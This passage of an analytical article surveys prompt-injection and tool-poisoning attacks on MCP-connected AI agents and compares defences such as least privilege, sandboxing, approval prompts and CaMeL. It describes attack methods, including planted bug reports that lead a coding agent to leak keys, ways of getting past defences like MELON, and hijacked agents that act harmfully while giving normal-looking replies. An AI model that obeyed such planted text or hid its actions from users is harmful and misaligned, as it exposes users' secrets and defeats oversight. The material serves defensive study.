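Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a scanner that checks tool descriptions when the agent first loads them. It looks for wording that resembles an instruction, encoded text and descriptions longer than 500 characters. The scanner rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios (44.4%) and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2%), most of them from public servers.

The wording check alone would have caught all 20. Some of the other 25 scenarios presented the instruction as a policy or wrote it in another language, and others put it somewhere the scanner didn't check, such as a tool response. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, for example as the one the model should use instead.

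### Two earlier benchmarks

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) added poisoned tools to the real tools of 45 MCP servers and tested models on 1,348 cases. The attacks had an average success rate of 36.5% across 20 model configurations, with a high of 72.8% for o1-mini. The study judged success only from the tool call the model wrote, without running any tools, and excluded invalid outputs from the success rates.

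An attack succeeded in their test if the model called a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. A call to the poisoned tool counted as a failure, because a user might notice it. In the Dynatrace test, about half the successes were calls to the hostile server's own tools, so similar behaviour could count as a success in one study and a failure in the other. The choice of test can greatly change the measured success rate. For example, attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded more than 60% of the time in the earlier study and 3.6% of the time in the later one.

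*MCP-SafetyBench* (Zong, Shen and colleagues, December 2025) tested 13 models on 245 cases. The agents ran multi-step tasks on real MCP servers, and a program then searched the record of each run for signs that the attack had achieved its aim. Attacks succeeded least often against Qwen3-235B (29.8%) and most often against o4-mini (48.2%).

Nearly half of these attacks aimed only to make the user's task fail, which is much easier than stealing a secret. About 12% of the cases changed the host, for instance by rewriting the user's request before it reached the model. These succeeded 81.9% of the time, which is unsurprising, since a model has little chance of noticing that the host has altered the request. Without these cases, the average success rate would fall from 39.9% to roughly 34%. Zong and colleagues also tried adding a safety warning to the user's request, which lowered the average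 by 1.2 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

| Study | What counts as a success | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, August 2025 | The model writes a call to a legitimate tool that would do what the attacker wants | 36.5% | Up to 72.8% |
| Zong and colleagues, December 2025 | The record of the run shows that the attack achieved its aim | 39.9% | 29.8% to 48.2% |
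| Shaikh and Montaruli, November 2026 | The agent carries out a suspicious call, or a request reaches the attacker's machine | 22.9% | 0.4% to 49.7% |

The three studies used different models, attacks and definitions of success, so the lower average in the latest one doesn't show that agents have become safer. The improvement among Anthropic's models within the Dynatrace test is better evidence of progress.

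### Prizes for breaking an agent

In late 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition in which people wrote the attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and its final reply showed no sign of it.

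The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, counting every attempt, including early drafts that participants later improved. But participants succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

The participants could read the preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, advantages that a real attacker usually lacks. But the agent responded only once to each attack, so they couldn't influence it gradually over a longer exchange. Most of the models ran with their reasoning turned off, which may have made some of them easier to fool. The competition was not fully independent, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta helped design the scenarios.

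Gray Swan repeated the competition several times in 2026, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it in the section on prompt injection. Beam's developer, Reflection, and other AI companies are also sponsoring a three-week public contest to attack agents in software that people actually use. A percentage in a developer's report can mislead if the report doesn't give the number of attempts, as the two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 show.

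### Attackers who adapt

The 45 Dynatrace scenarios were based on published techniques and were the same for every model, whereas a real attacker can change the text until the attack works. Shaikh and Montaruli acknowledge that some models may have done well because their training data included similar attacks.

Researchers call such an attacker adaptive, but *PIPETTE* (2026) points out that they use the word for two abilities. One is knowing how a defence works and designing the attack around it. The other is attacking the same system repeatedly and using each result to improve the next attempt. An attacker may have either or both.

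Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attacks in October 2025. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection, and others stop users from getting harmful answers out of a model. Most had originally reported success rates near zero. The researchers had a program propose an attack, score the result, keep the best attempts and revise them, and they broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time:

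- Two defences that work through the prompt had attack success rates as low as 1% against fixed attacks. One marks parts of the text with special symbols, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Adaptive attacks beat both more than 95% of the time.
- Meta SecAlign, a model trained on examples of attacks, went from 2% to 96%.
- Adaptive attacks got past three separate detectors more than 90% of the time, and past a fourth, PIGuard, 71% of the time.

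Knowing how a defence called MELON works helps an attacker get past it. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request in the second run with a harmless one to summarise the tool responses. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the call probably came from planted text. The automated attack succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know this. When the attacker did, the attack found text that had different effects in the two runs, and succeeded 95% of the time.

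On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in an online competition collectively succeeded in every one. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and did not try to measure the cost of an attack, so these rates don't show what an ordinary criminal could achieve. The study is strong evidence that a low success rate for fixed attacks is a poor guide to how well a defence will resist a determined attacker.

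A failed adaptive attack is also weak evidence that a defence is robust. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a way to train models to resist injections, tested its defence with PISmith, an automated attacker that learns from its successes. PISmith never succeeded against most of the models, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not present this result as evidence of robustness.

Their caution was justified. In September 2026, Yin, Jin and colleagues reported in *Climbing the Hill* that PISmith also scored 0% against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. They then trained the attacker on easier models first. With ten tries at each of 560 test cases, it succeeded in 93.8% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6-Terra. The same attacker succeeded in 47.3% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which was not used in its training.

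The attacker had practised on the benchmark's GitHub tasks, and it succeeded more often on those against Terra (58.3%) than on shopping tasks (31.7%). Its success rate might be lower still on unfamiliar kinds of work. But the models hadn't changed when the success rate rose from 0% to 45%, so the earlier 0% was due to a weak attacker.

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (November 2026) reports a smaller gain. A ready-made attack succeeded in 2 of 80 scenarios, and an adaptive one succeeded in 6 with up to 25 queries. More capable models were more successful attackers, and Gemini 4 Argon was the most successful. Attacks may therefore improve as models do, even if the attackers learn nothing new.

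### A hundred attempts

A low success rate is less of an obstacle to an attacker who can try again. In the Dynatrace test, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.4% of the time against Claude Fable 5. At those rates, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be about 78% against Opus 4.8 (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰) and about 33% against Fable 5 (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰).

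| Independent attempts | At 1.5% each | At 0.4% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 14% | 4% |
| 100 | 78% | 33% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 98% |

Real attempts are not independent, because the same text tends to have the same effect on the same model. Shaikh and Montaruli ran their whole test twice, and 93.5% of the combinations gave the same result both times. If every run had independently had a 22.9% chance of success, about 65% would have matched. In the Gray Swan competition, attacks that had worked on a Claude or GPT model worked again at least half the time, even though very few attempts against those models succeeded.

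An average success rate can combine attacks that nearly always work with attacks that nearly never do. Suppose 1.5% of all possible attacks on a model always work and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one at random and sends it 100 times has a 1.5% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker who sends 100 different attacks chosen at random has about a 78% chance.

The results against GPT-5.6-Terra fall between these extremes. Yin and colleagues found that a single attempt succeeded 18.3% of the time and that ten attempts succeeded in 45.0% of cases. If the attempts had been independent, ten would have succeeded in about 87% of cases (1 − 0.817¹⁰). Some cases were much harder than others, and further tries at the hardest ones added little.

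If an attacker doesn't learn from failed attempts, the calculation for independent attempts gives an upper limit on the average chance of success against a randomly chosen target. An attacker who does learn can exceed that limit. Attackers can also share what works. One template from the Gray Swan competition, with small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against 9 models. A defender who notices the first few attempts can block later ones, which lowers the chance of success.

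### What the averages leave out

None of these rates predicts how often a developer's agent will be hijacked. In the Dynatrace test, the hostile server was always connected, the agent always had the tools it needed to leak the secret, and no person reviewed the calls. A prediction would also need the chance that a hostile server gets installed and the chance that someone stops the call, and neither is known.

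The average success rate also depends on how many scenarios of each kind the researchers included. Adding more attacks that rarely work would have lowered it without any change in the agents. An attacker has no reason to use the same mixture and would concentrate on whatever works best against the chosen model.

Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their rates as a measure of security in real use, but note that even a low rate matters for an agent that reads thousands of outside texts a day. How much it matters depends on how many of those texts contain an attack, since harmless ones add no risk of injection. At a success rate of 0.5% per attack, a thousand hostile emails would produce about five successful injections on average.

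The rates are more useful for comparing models under the same conditions. A developer choosing between Claude Opus 4.8 and Amazon Nova Pro has good reason to expect fewer successful attacks with Claude. The difference between 0.4% and 1.5% is less informative because it is based on two successful attacks against one model and eight against the other.

### Correct answers from compromised runs

The user of a hijacked agent often sees only a normal reply, so a developer can't rely on visible mistakes to reveal an attack. In one scenario from the Gray Swan competition, the user asked for a summary of urgent emails. Planted text made the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out, and nothing in the summary showed that it was missing.

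An agent's answer can also be completely correct even when the attack succeeds. In *SINGED*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do routine jobs, such as removing personal details from a document, and offered them three programs with similar names. All three produced exactly the same output, but one was a counterfeit that also did something forbidden, such as sending data out or reading an unrelated file. The researchers didn't plant any instructions, and the agents could read each program's code before running it.

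Across 20 models and 1,500 trials, agents ran a counterfeit program 167 times (11.1%) and still completed the user's task each time. The counterfeit was first in the list in 162 of those 167 trials. In a separate set of 180 trials, agents ran the counterfeit 27 times, each time after inspecting only one program.

Seven of the models never ran the counterfeit program when they had safe alternatives, but they ran it in 55 of 175 trials when it was the only program on offer. A developer who needs an unusual tool may also find only one program.

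Xu and colleagues took their idea from a real case. OpenAI had released a program called Privacy Filter, which runs on the user's own machine and removes personal information from text. Someone published a copy on Hugging Face with the same description and functions, plus malware that stole data.

The evidence of a compromise is in the record of what the agent installed, which files it opened and where it sent data. Better checking of the answers can't reveal the compromise if a safe run and a compromised run produce the same output from the same request. With equal numbers of each, no method that uses only the request and the output could average better than 50% accuracy in telling them apart.

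## What limits the damage when an injection gets through?

Every model in the Dynatrace test followed instructions from a hostile server at least twice, so anyone who connects an agent to outside text should expect it to follow an attacker's instructions sometimes. The damage then depends on whether the agent has a tool that can carry out those instructions and whether anything blocks the call.

If the planted bug report works, the coding assistant will try to fetch a key from the private file store and send it to the attacker. Ordinary software outside the model can still prevent the theft at several points.

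### Fewer permissions and separate credentials

Least privilege means giving a program only the access that its current task needs. To fix a bug, the coding assistant has to read public bug reports and edit one project's source code, but it doesn't need the folder that holds the company's keys. If the file-store server runs under an account that can't open that folder, the planted request fails at its first step, even if it fools the model.

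The agent's credentials have to limit the damage. A system prompt instruction to stay out of private repositories is only more text in the model's input, and the model may not follow it, whereas GitHub itself enforces the limits of a token that covers one public repository. Narrower credentials would have prevented the leaks in both the GitHub and Supabase cases. Using separate credentials for each task also limits the damage. For example, an agent that sorts bug reports can use a token that expires when the job ends and can't publish a release.

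It is hard to know in advance which permissions a task needs. In Progent, a research system, a language model works out the permissions from the user's request and updates them during the run, while fixed rules enforce them. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent and nine other defences against an automated attacker that revises its planted text over six rounds, using only how often each version succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini on the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 52.4% to 7.7%. The share of tasks completed without an attack fell only from 66.7% to 63.2%.

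On AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks, the same defence reduced task completion from 46.7% to 6.7%. Tight permissions suit predictable tasks much better than tasks whose needs emerge along the way. They also can't prevent an agent from misusing access that its task requires, such as by writing a security flaw into source code it is allowed to edit.

### What an MCP login proves

MCP has its own rules for issuing credentials to hosts. They are optional and apply to servers reached over the web, while a local server normally takes its credentials from the machine it runs on. The official specification has tightened the rules in stages:

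- The March 2025 version adopted OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons. The user approves access through a login service, and the host receives a token instead of a password.
- Since June 2025, the client has had to name the server it wants a token for, and a server has had to reject tokens meant for any other. A hostile time zone server therefore can't take the token it receives and use it at the issue tracker.
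- The November 2025 version lets a server ask for further permissions when a task needs them, so an agent can start with few.
- The revision of 28 July 2026 has the client check which login service sent a reply, if the reply names one, against the service it started with. This makes it harder for an attacker to confuse two logins and obtain a code meant for someone else.

Many servers don't use any of this. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers that found 40.55% had no authentication.

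A perfect login wouldn't stop the planted bug report. The token shows that the host may request bug reports, and the encrypted connection shows that the reply came from the tracker's company. The stranger's report arrives over that connection along with nine harmless ones, and the login doesn't show who wrote which paragraph. The agents in the GitHub and Supabase cases had valid credentials too. Authorisation limits what the agent can do after it has read the text, so limiting the token's permissions matters more than proving identity.

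### Isolation and outgoing connections

Isolation has already stopped a leak in testing. In Kao and colleagues' README experiment, OpenDevin's sandbox kept the private file from leaving the machine.

A list of permitted addresses works better than a list of forbidden ones, because an attacker can always register a new address. The coding assistant's list might contain only the issue tracker and a package registry. The limit has to cover every process the agent can start. Otherwise, the agent could write a script that connects to addresses its web-request tool can't reach. The limit also has to cover address lookups, which carried the data out in the Claude Code flaw involving `ping`.

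An attacker can still get data out through permitted services. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that if the sandbox allows email, an injected prompt can make the agent send sensitive data in a plausible message. The GitHub demonstration leaked data through GitHub, which any developer's list of permitted services would include. A network filter can normally detect only a connection to an approved service, not whether the data is going to a private or a public repository. Besides the list, the developer needs to give the agent credentials that can't write to public places.

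A sandbox also protects only what is outside it on the same machine or network. An agent with a token that can delete a remote database can still delete it from inside a strict sandbox. Isolation doesn't keep poisoned text from the model either, so the agent can still mislead the user, as Shaikh and Montaruli point out about the sandbox in smolagents.

### Asking the user

An approval prompt leaves the final decision to a person, who needs to see what the call will do. The tests of Cursor and other hosts showed that the dialog may hide part of the call. Even a dialog that showed all of it wouldn't explain why the model requested it. Agno, one of the frameworks in the Dynatrace study, can ask for confirmation before it runs a tool, but it doesn't tell the user which tool description prompted the request.

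There is little evidence on how people handle these decisions, and most of it is discouraging. None of Kao and colleagues' participants found the planted setup instructions suspicious, and most of the Codex sessions that passed through Liu and colleagues' decoy routers ran commands without prompting the user. But the participants hadn't been told to look for attacks, and people who buy resold model access may be less careful than most. Neither study followed one person through the hundreds of requests that an agent's user faces.

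Repetition probably makes people less careful. Suppose an agent asks for approval 50 times a day, 250 days a year, and only one of those 12,500 requests is harmful. Until that request arrives, which could be months, reading every request takes time each day and has no visible benefit over approving them all.

Permissions and sandboxing can handle most routine calls without asking the user, so approval is needed only for actions that send data out, publish something or delete it. More specific approval prompts would also help. "Send `keys.txt` to an address found in a stranger's bug report?" is much easier to judge than "Allow web request?" The host can show the more specific prompt only if it has tracked where each value came from.

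### A plan written before the data arrives

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps this record and also stops outside text from adding actions to the agent's plan. It builds on Willison's earlier "dual LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how the parts work together:

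1. The privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a short program in a restricted version of Python. It doesn't see the untrusted content that tools return.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from untrusted text, such as an email address, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
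4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, a policy for that tool checks the labels on the arguments and allows or refuses the call.

Separating the two models protects the choice of actions, but an attacker could still influence a value, for example by getting the quarantined model to return the wrong email address. The labels and policies are meant to catch this. Untrusted data may also determine which of a plan's branches the interpreter takes, but it can't add a new branch.

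### The planted bug report under CaMeL

The developer asks the coding assistant to look at the newest bug reports and fix the simplest one. A privileged model might write the plan below. The policies are examples, since someone has to write them for each tool.

| Step in the plan | Label on the result | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch the ten newest bug reports | From outsiders; anyone may read | Allow |
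| Have the quarantined model pick the simplest and return a file name and a description of the bug | From outsiders | No tool call to check |
| Open that file | Private; influenced by outsiders | Allow only inside the project's source folder, because an outsider supplied the name |
| Have the quarantined model write a corrected version | Private; influenced by outsiders | No tool call to check |
| Save the corrected file | Private; influenced by outsiders | Ask the developer to approve the change |
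| Run the tests | Private; influenced by outsiders | Allow only in a sandbox without network access |

The planted request for a key reaches the quarantined model in the second step. Even if the injection fully succeeds there, that model can't open a file or contact a website. The worst it can do is return a false value, such as the name of the key file instead of `clock.py`. The policy in the third step then blocks the attempt to open the key file.

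Without that policy, the key could end up in the corrected source code, but the plan would still have no step that sends anything to the web. If the developer had also asked for a summary on a public page, the plan would include an outgoing call, and a policy on that call could block any value labeled for the developer only.

The attacker can still influence the fix. The label shows that outsiders affected the new code but not whether the code is sound, so the developer has to review it. The final step also runs that code, so the tests need a sandbox even in an agent with a fixed plan.

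### What the protection costs

Ma and colleagues tested CaMeL on 57 AgentDojo tasks and 389 task-attack pairs. The table shows the results for their automated attacker, except for task completion, which they measured without attacks.

| Model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 0.0% | 66.7% | 26.3% |
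| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.8% | 77.2% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 0.3% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 0.5% | 89.5% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% | 70.2% | 40.4% |

CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defences, and all its failures came in the travel tasks. But agents using it completed far fewer tasks. For Claude Haiku 4.5, successful attacks fell from seven to two, while completed tasks fell from 40 to 23. Few developers would accept that trade-off for ordinary work, though some might for an agent that moves money.

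The comparison slightly understates CaMeL's benefit, because a stronger attacker might raise the undefended rate. CaMeL's protection relies on the plan and the policies, so better wording helps an attacker much less against it than against a filter. For example, the detector PIGuard blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the attacks on GPT-4o-mini once the attacker could revise them.

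In a second test, Nikolaou and colleagues ran CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no injections, and it completed 49. It completed 21 of the 57 tasks that both studies used, close to the 23 in the other test. It did much better on office tasks such as email and calendars, completing 28 of 40. CaMeL's policies blocked at least 17 of the 97 tasks, and at least 22 failed because the plan didn't do what the user wanted. Better planning models would probably reduce the planning failures, but the number of blocked tasks depends mainly on the policies.

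*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also significantly slower than defences based on prompts or filters. It notes that CaMeL requires the model to write a program, which is usually longer than an ordinary tool call.

ROPE, a newer system, traces each sensitive argument to its source and blocks the call if that source is untrusted content. With GPT-4o-mini, it completed 59.6% of tasks and allowed 4.4% of the revised attacks. For many uses, that is a better balance than CaMeL's. However, Ma is also first author on the paper that introduced ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

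### When the next step depends on a document

Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user leaves to outside content, which helps explain what a fixed plan can and can't do.

| What the request leaves open | Example | With a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Change my address to the one I give here | Works |
| Some of the details | Pay the bill in this file | The plan works, but the policy has to decide whether to trust the payee |
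| The actions themselves | Do everything on the to-do list at this web address | Fails, unless the plan already includes every action the list might ask for |

In one attack, the planted text looked like an ordinary bill with the attacker's account as the payee. It contained no sentence that read like a command, and GPT-4o-mini paid it. A policy that accepts only payees supplied by the user would have stopped the payment, but it would also block a legitimate bill from a new supplier. The agent could ask the user to confirm the payee, which would add another approval prompt.

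For the to-do list, the privileged model would have to read untrusted text before writing the plan, which CaMeL is designed to prevent. The same problem arises when an agent has to learn an unfamiliar service from its documentation. Undefended agents are also most vulnerable on such tasks. With GPT-4o-mini, a fixed attack succeeded in 87.5% of the cases that left the action open and 43.3% of those that left nothing open, although only 24 cases left the action open.

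Benchmarks can hide this limit. Only 4 of the 57 AgentDojo tasks leave the action open, compared with 12 of 60 in AgentDyn. Ma and colleagues report that AgentDyn found CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks with any model. They didn't repeat the test because CaMeL needs extensive policies written for each set of tools. Missing policies may account for part of the result.

The coding assistant's task is somewhere in between. With the plan in the table, the assistant could fix a wrong date in one file, but it couldn't follow a report's instructions to install version 3 and set the clock to 29 February, or choose a different file to look in after reading an error message. Most debugging requires steps like these, so the developer might use a fixed plan for simple bugs and an ordinary agent with no access to keys for the rest.

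### Repairing and extending fixed plans

Later systems try to recover some of this flexibility or close gaps in the protection. CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before running any of it, by building a model of every path the plan could take and testing that model against rules. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. Nikolaou and colleagues could express 22 of CaMeL's 28 policies for these tasks as rules of this kind. The other six depend on facts known only during the run, such as who can currently read a shared file.

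CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about the order of steps, such as requiring approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. In a small test with seven deliberately unsafe plans, CaMeLoT caught all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues chose rules that CaMeL's call-by-call checks can't easily express, so the test shows that the two systems differ in scope but gives little evidence of how often that difference matters.

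*Kaer* (2026) deals with plans that fail partway. The system writes a new plan during the run, but its feedback must come from a list of failure conditions fixed before deployment. In the coding assistant, the planner could be notified that a file was missing without reading an error message that an attacker might have written. It still couldn't use a bug report to determine that it should install version 3.

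An attacker can also change what a plan acts on without changing the plan itself. *Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack on a version of CaMeL for agents that operate a screen. The plan is to upvote a certain forum post, and a separate model finds the button. The attacker writes in the forum that the voting controls have changed, so that the model will choose the wrong one. The plan still matches the user's request, but the click may land on a different post.

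The protection can fail again when several agents work together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which one agent reads a database, another sends messages, and a third coordinates them, each running CaMeL:

1. The user asks for a summary of job applicants to go to a colleague on Slack.
2. The database contains a planted request to email the data to an outside address.
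3. The database agent and the coordinator treat the text as untrusted, and their plans don't change.
4. The coordinator puts the summary into its instruction to the messaging agent.
5. The messaging agent treats that instruction as its user's request, so its privileged model reads the planted text and adds an email to the plan.

The proposed remedy sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents separately and keeps their labels attached. On a purpose-built benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the remedy. Attacks can get through the gap left by running CaMeL on each agent, but the benchmark's attacks rarely did. The remedy also reduced task completion, though only modestly for the strongest models. The tests applied no policies to the data itself, so they measure protection of the agents' actions but not of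 every value passed between them.

### Five reports and five rejections

The developer can set permissions and answer prompts, but only those who build the agent's software can add labels and fixed plans. Shaikh and Montaruli sent five vulnerability reports to four of the companies and projects that build such software, and all four declined to treat the problem as theirs to fix.

| Product | Problem reported | Reason for rejection |
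|---|---|---|
| LangChain | It passes on server text without checking whether it is authentic | The library is meant to pass information on exactly, and is "not the appropriate place for any sort of validation" |
| LangChain | It skips the check of a tool's arguments against the schema | It works as intended |
| Microsoft's AutoGen | A server can change a tool's schema | The attacker must already control the server, and the documentation describes servers as trusted |
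| The official MCP software library | A server can change a tool after approval | The protection is the host's review of tool calls |
| Haystack | Poisoned tool descriptions reach the model | Connecting a server is a matter of trusted configuration, and users should vet it like any outside service |

Each answer has some merit. The MCP project is right that a notice of changes is poor protection when the attacker's server sends it. However, reviewing individual calls doesn't reveal that a tool's description has changed. A host could detect that by storing a hash of the description. Microsoft's answer applies much better to a hostile local server, which can already run code on the machine, than to a remote server that an attacker takes over after the user has vetted it. LangChain's first answer is reasonable because a filter on descriptions would miss many attacks and reject some legitimate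 tools. Its second is harder to defend because software routinely checks arguments against a schema, without needing to judge language. Haystack's developer, deepset, agreed to explain the risk more clearly in its documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli conclude that nobody at any layer takes responsibility for agent security. Their five vulnerability reports are modest support for such a broad claim. A company can reject a report and still improve its defaults later. None of the reports concerned a model or a finished application such as Cursor, so they don't show how the makers of either would have responded. Shaikh and Montaruli also interpret LangChain's replies as passing responsibility to model providers, but the passages they quote don't mention model providers.

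### Who should act?

*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) suggests dividing the work of defence among the parties involved. For each attack, the main defence would sit at the earliest point where someone has both the information and the authority to prevent it, and a second party would provide a fallback. The paper also finds that existing defences concentrate on tools and leave gaps in the host, the network connection and the supply chain.

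Only **model developers** can train a model to resist planted text, and the differences between models in the Dynatrace test show that developers' choices matter. An improvement to a model reaches every agent that uses it. But developers can't know which of a company's repositories are confidential, and they don't control which tools the model gets.

**Framework and host makers** can monitor the most, because their software handles the user's request, every tool description and every response, and carries out the calls. It can therefore label values, limit outgoing data, detect changed descriptions and show a useful approval prompt. A safe default would also protect developers who have never heard of tool poisoning. The makers object that strict defaults break legitimate tasks, and CaMeL's results support this objection. Letting developers relax the limits would be a better response to that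 problem than offering none.

**Server authors** can offer read-only modes and narrow permissions, leave out text that a task doesn't need, and label text written by outsiders. They can't judge whether a passage is dangerous, because they don't know what else the agent can reach.

**Deployers**, the people or companies that put an agent into use, choose the servers and hold the credentials. Only they know that a project's name is secret or that a payment over a certain amount needs a second signature. They also bear much of the damage, so they have a strong reason to act. But a small company can't inspect a framework's code or build its own version of CaMeL, so "the user should vet it" is often advice that the user can't follow.

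A deployer comparing products also needs to know which part of each product stopped an attack. *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer* (Han, 2026) proposes replacing the single attack success rate with four outcomes: the model refuses, the model starts and then stops on its own, the surrounding software blocks the action, or the attack succeeds. Two agents with the same attack success rate may differ greatly in how often each of the other three outcomes occurs. An agent whose software blocks harmful calls would keep that protection after a change of model.
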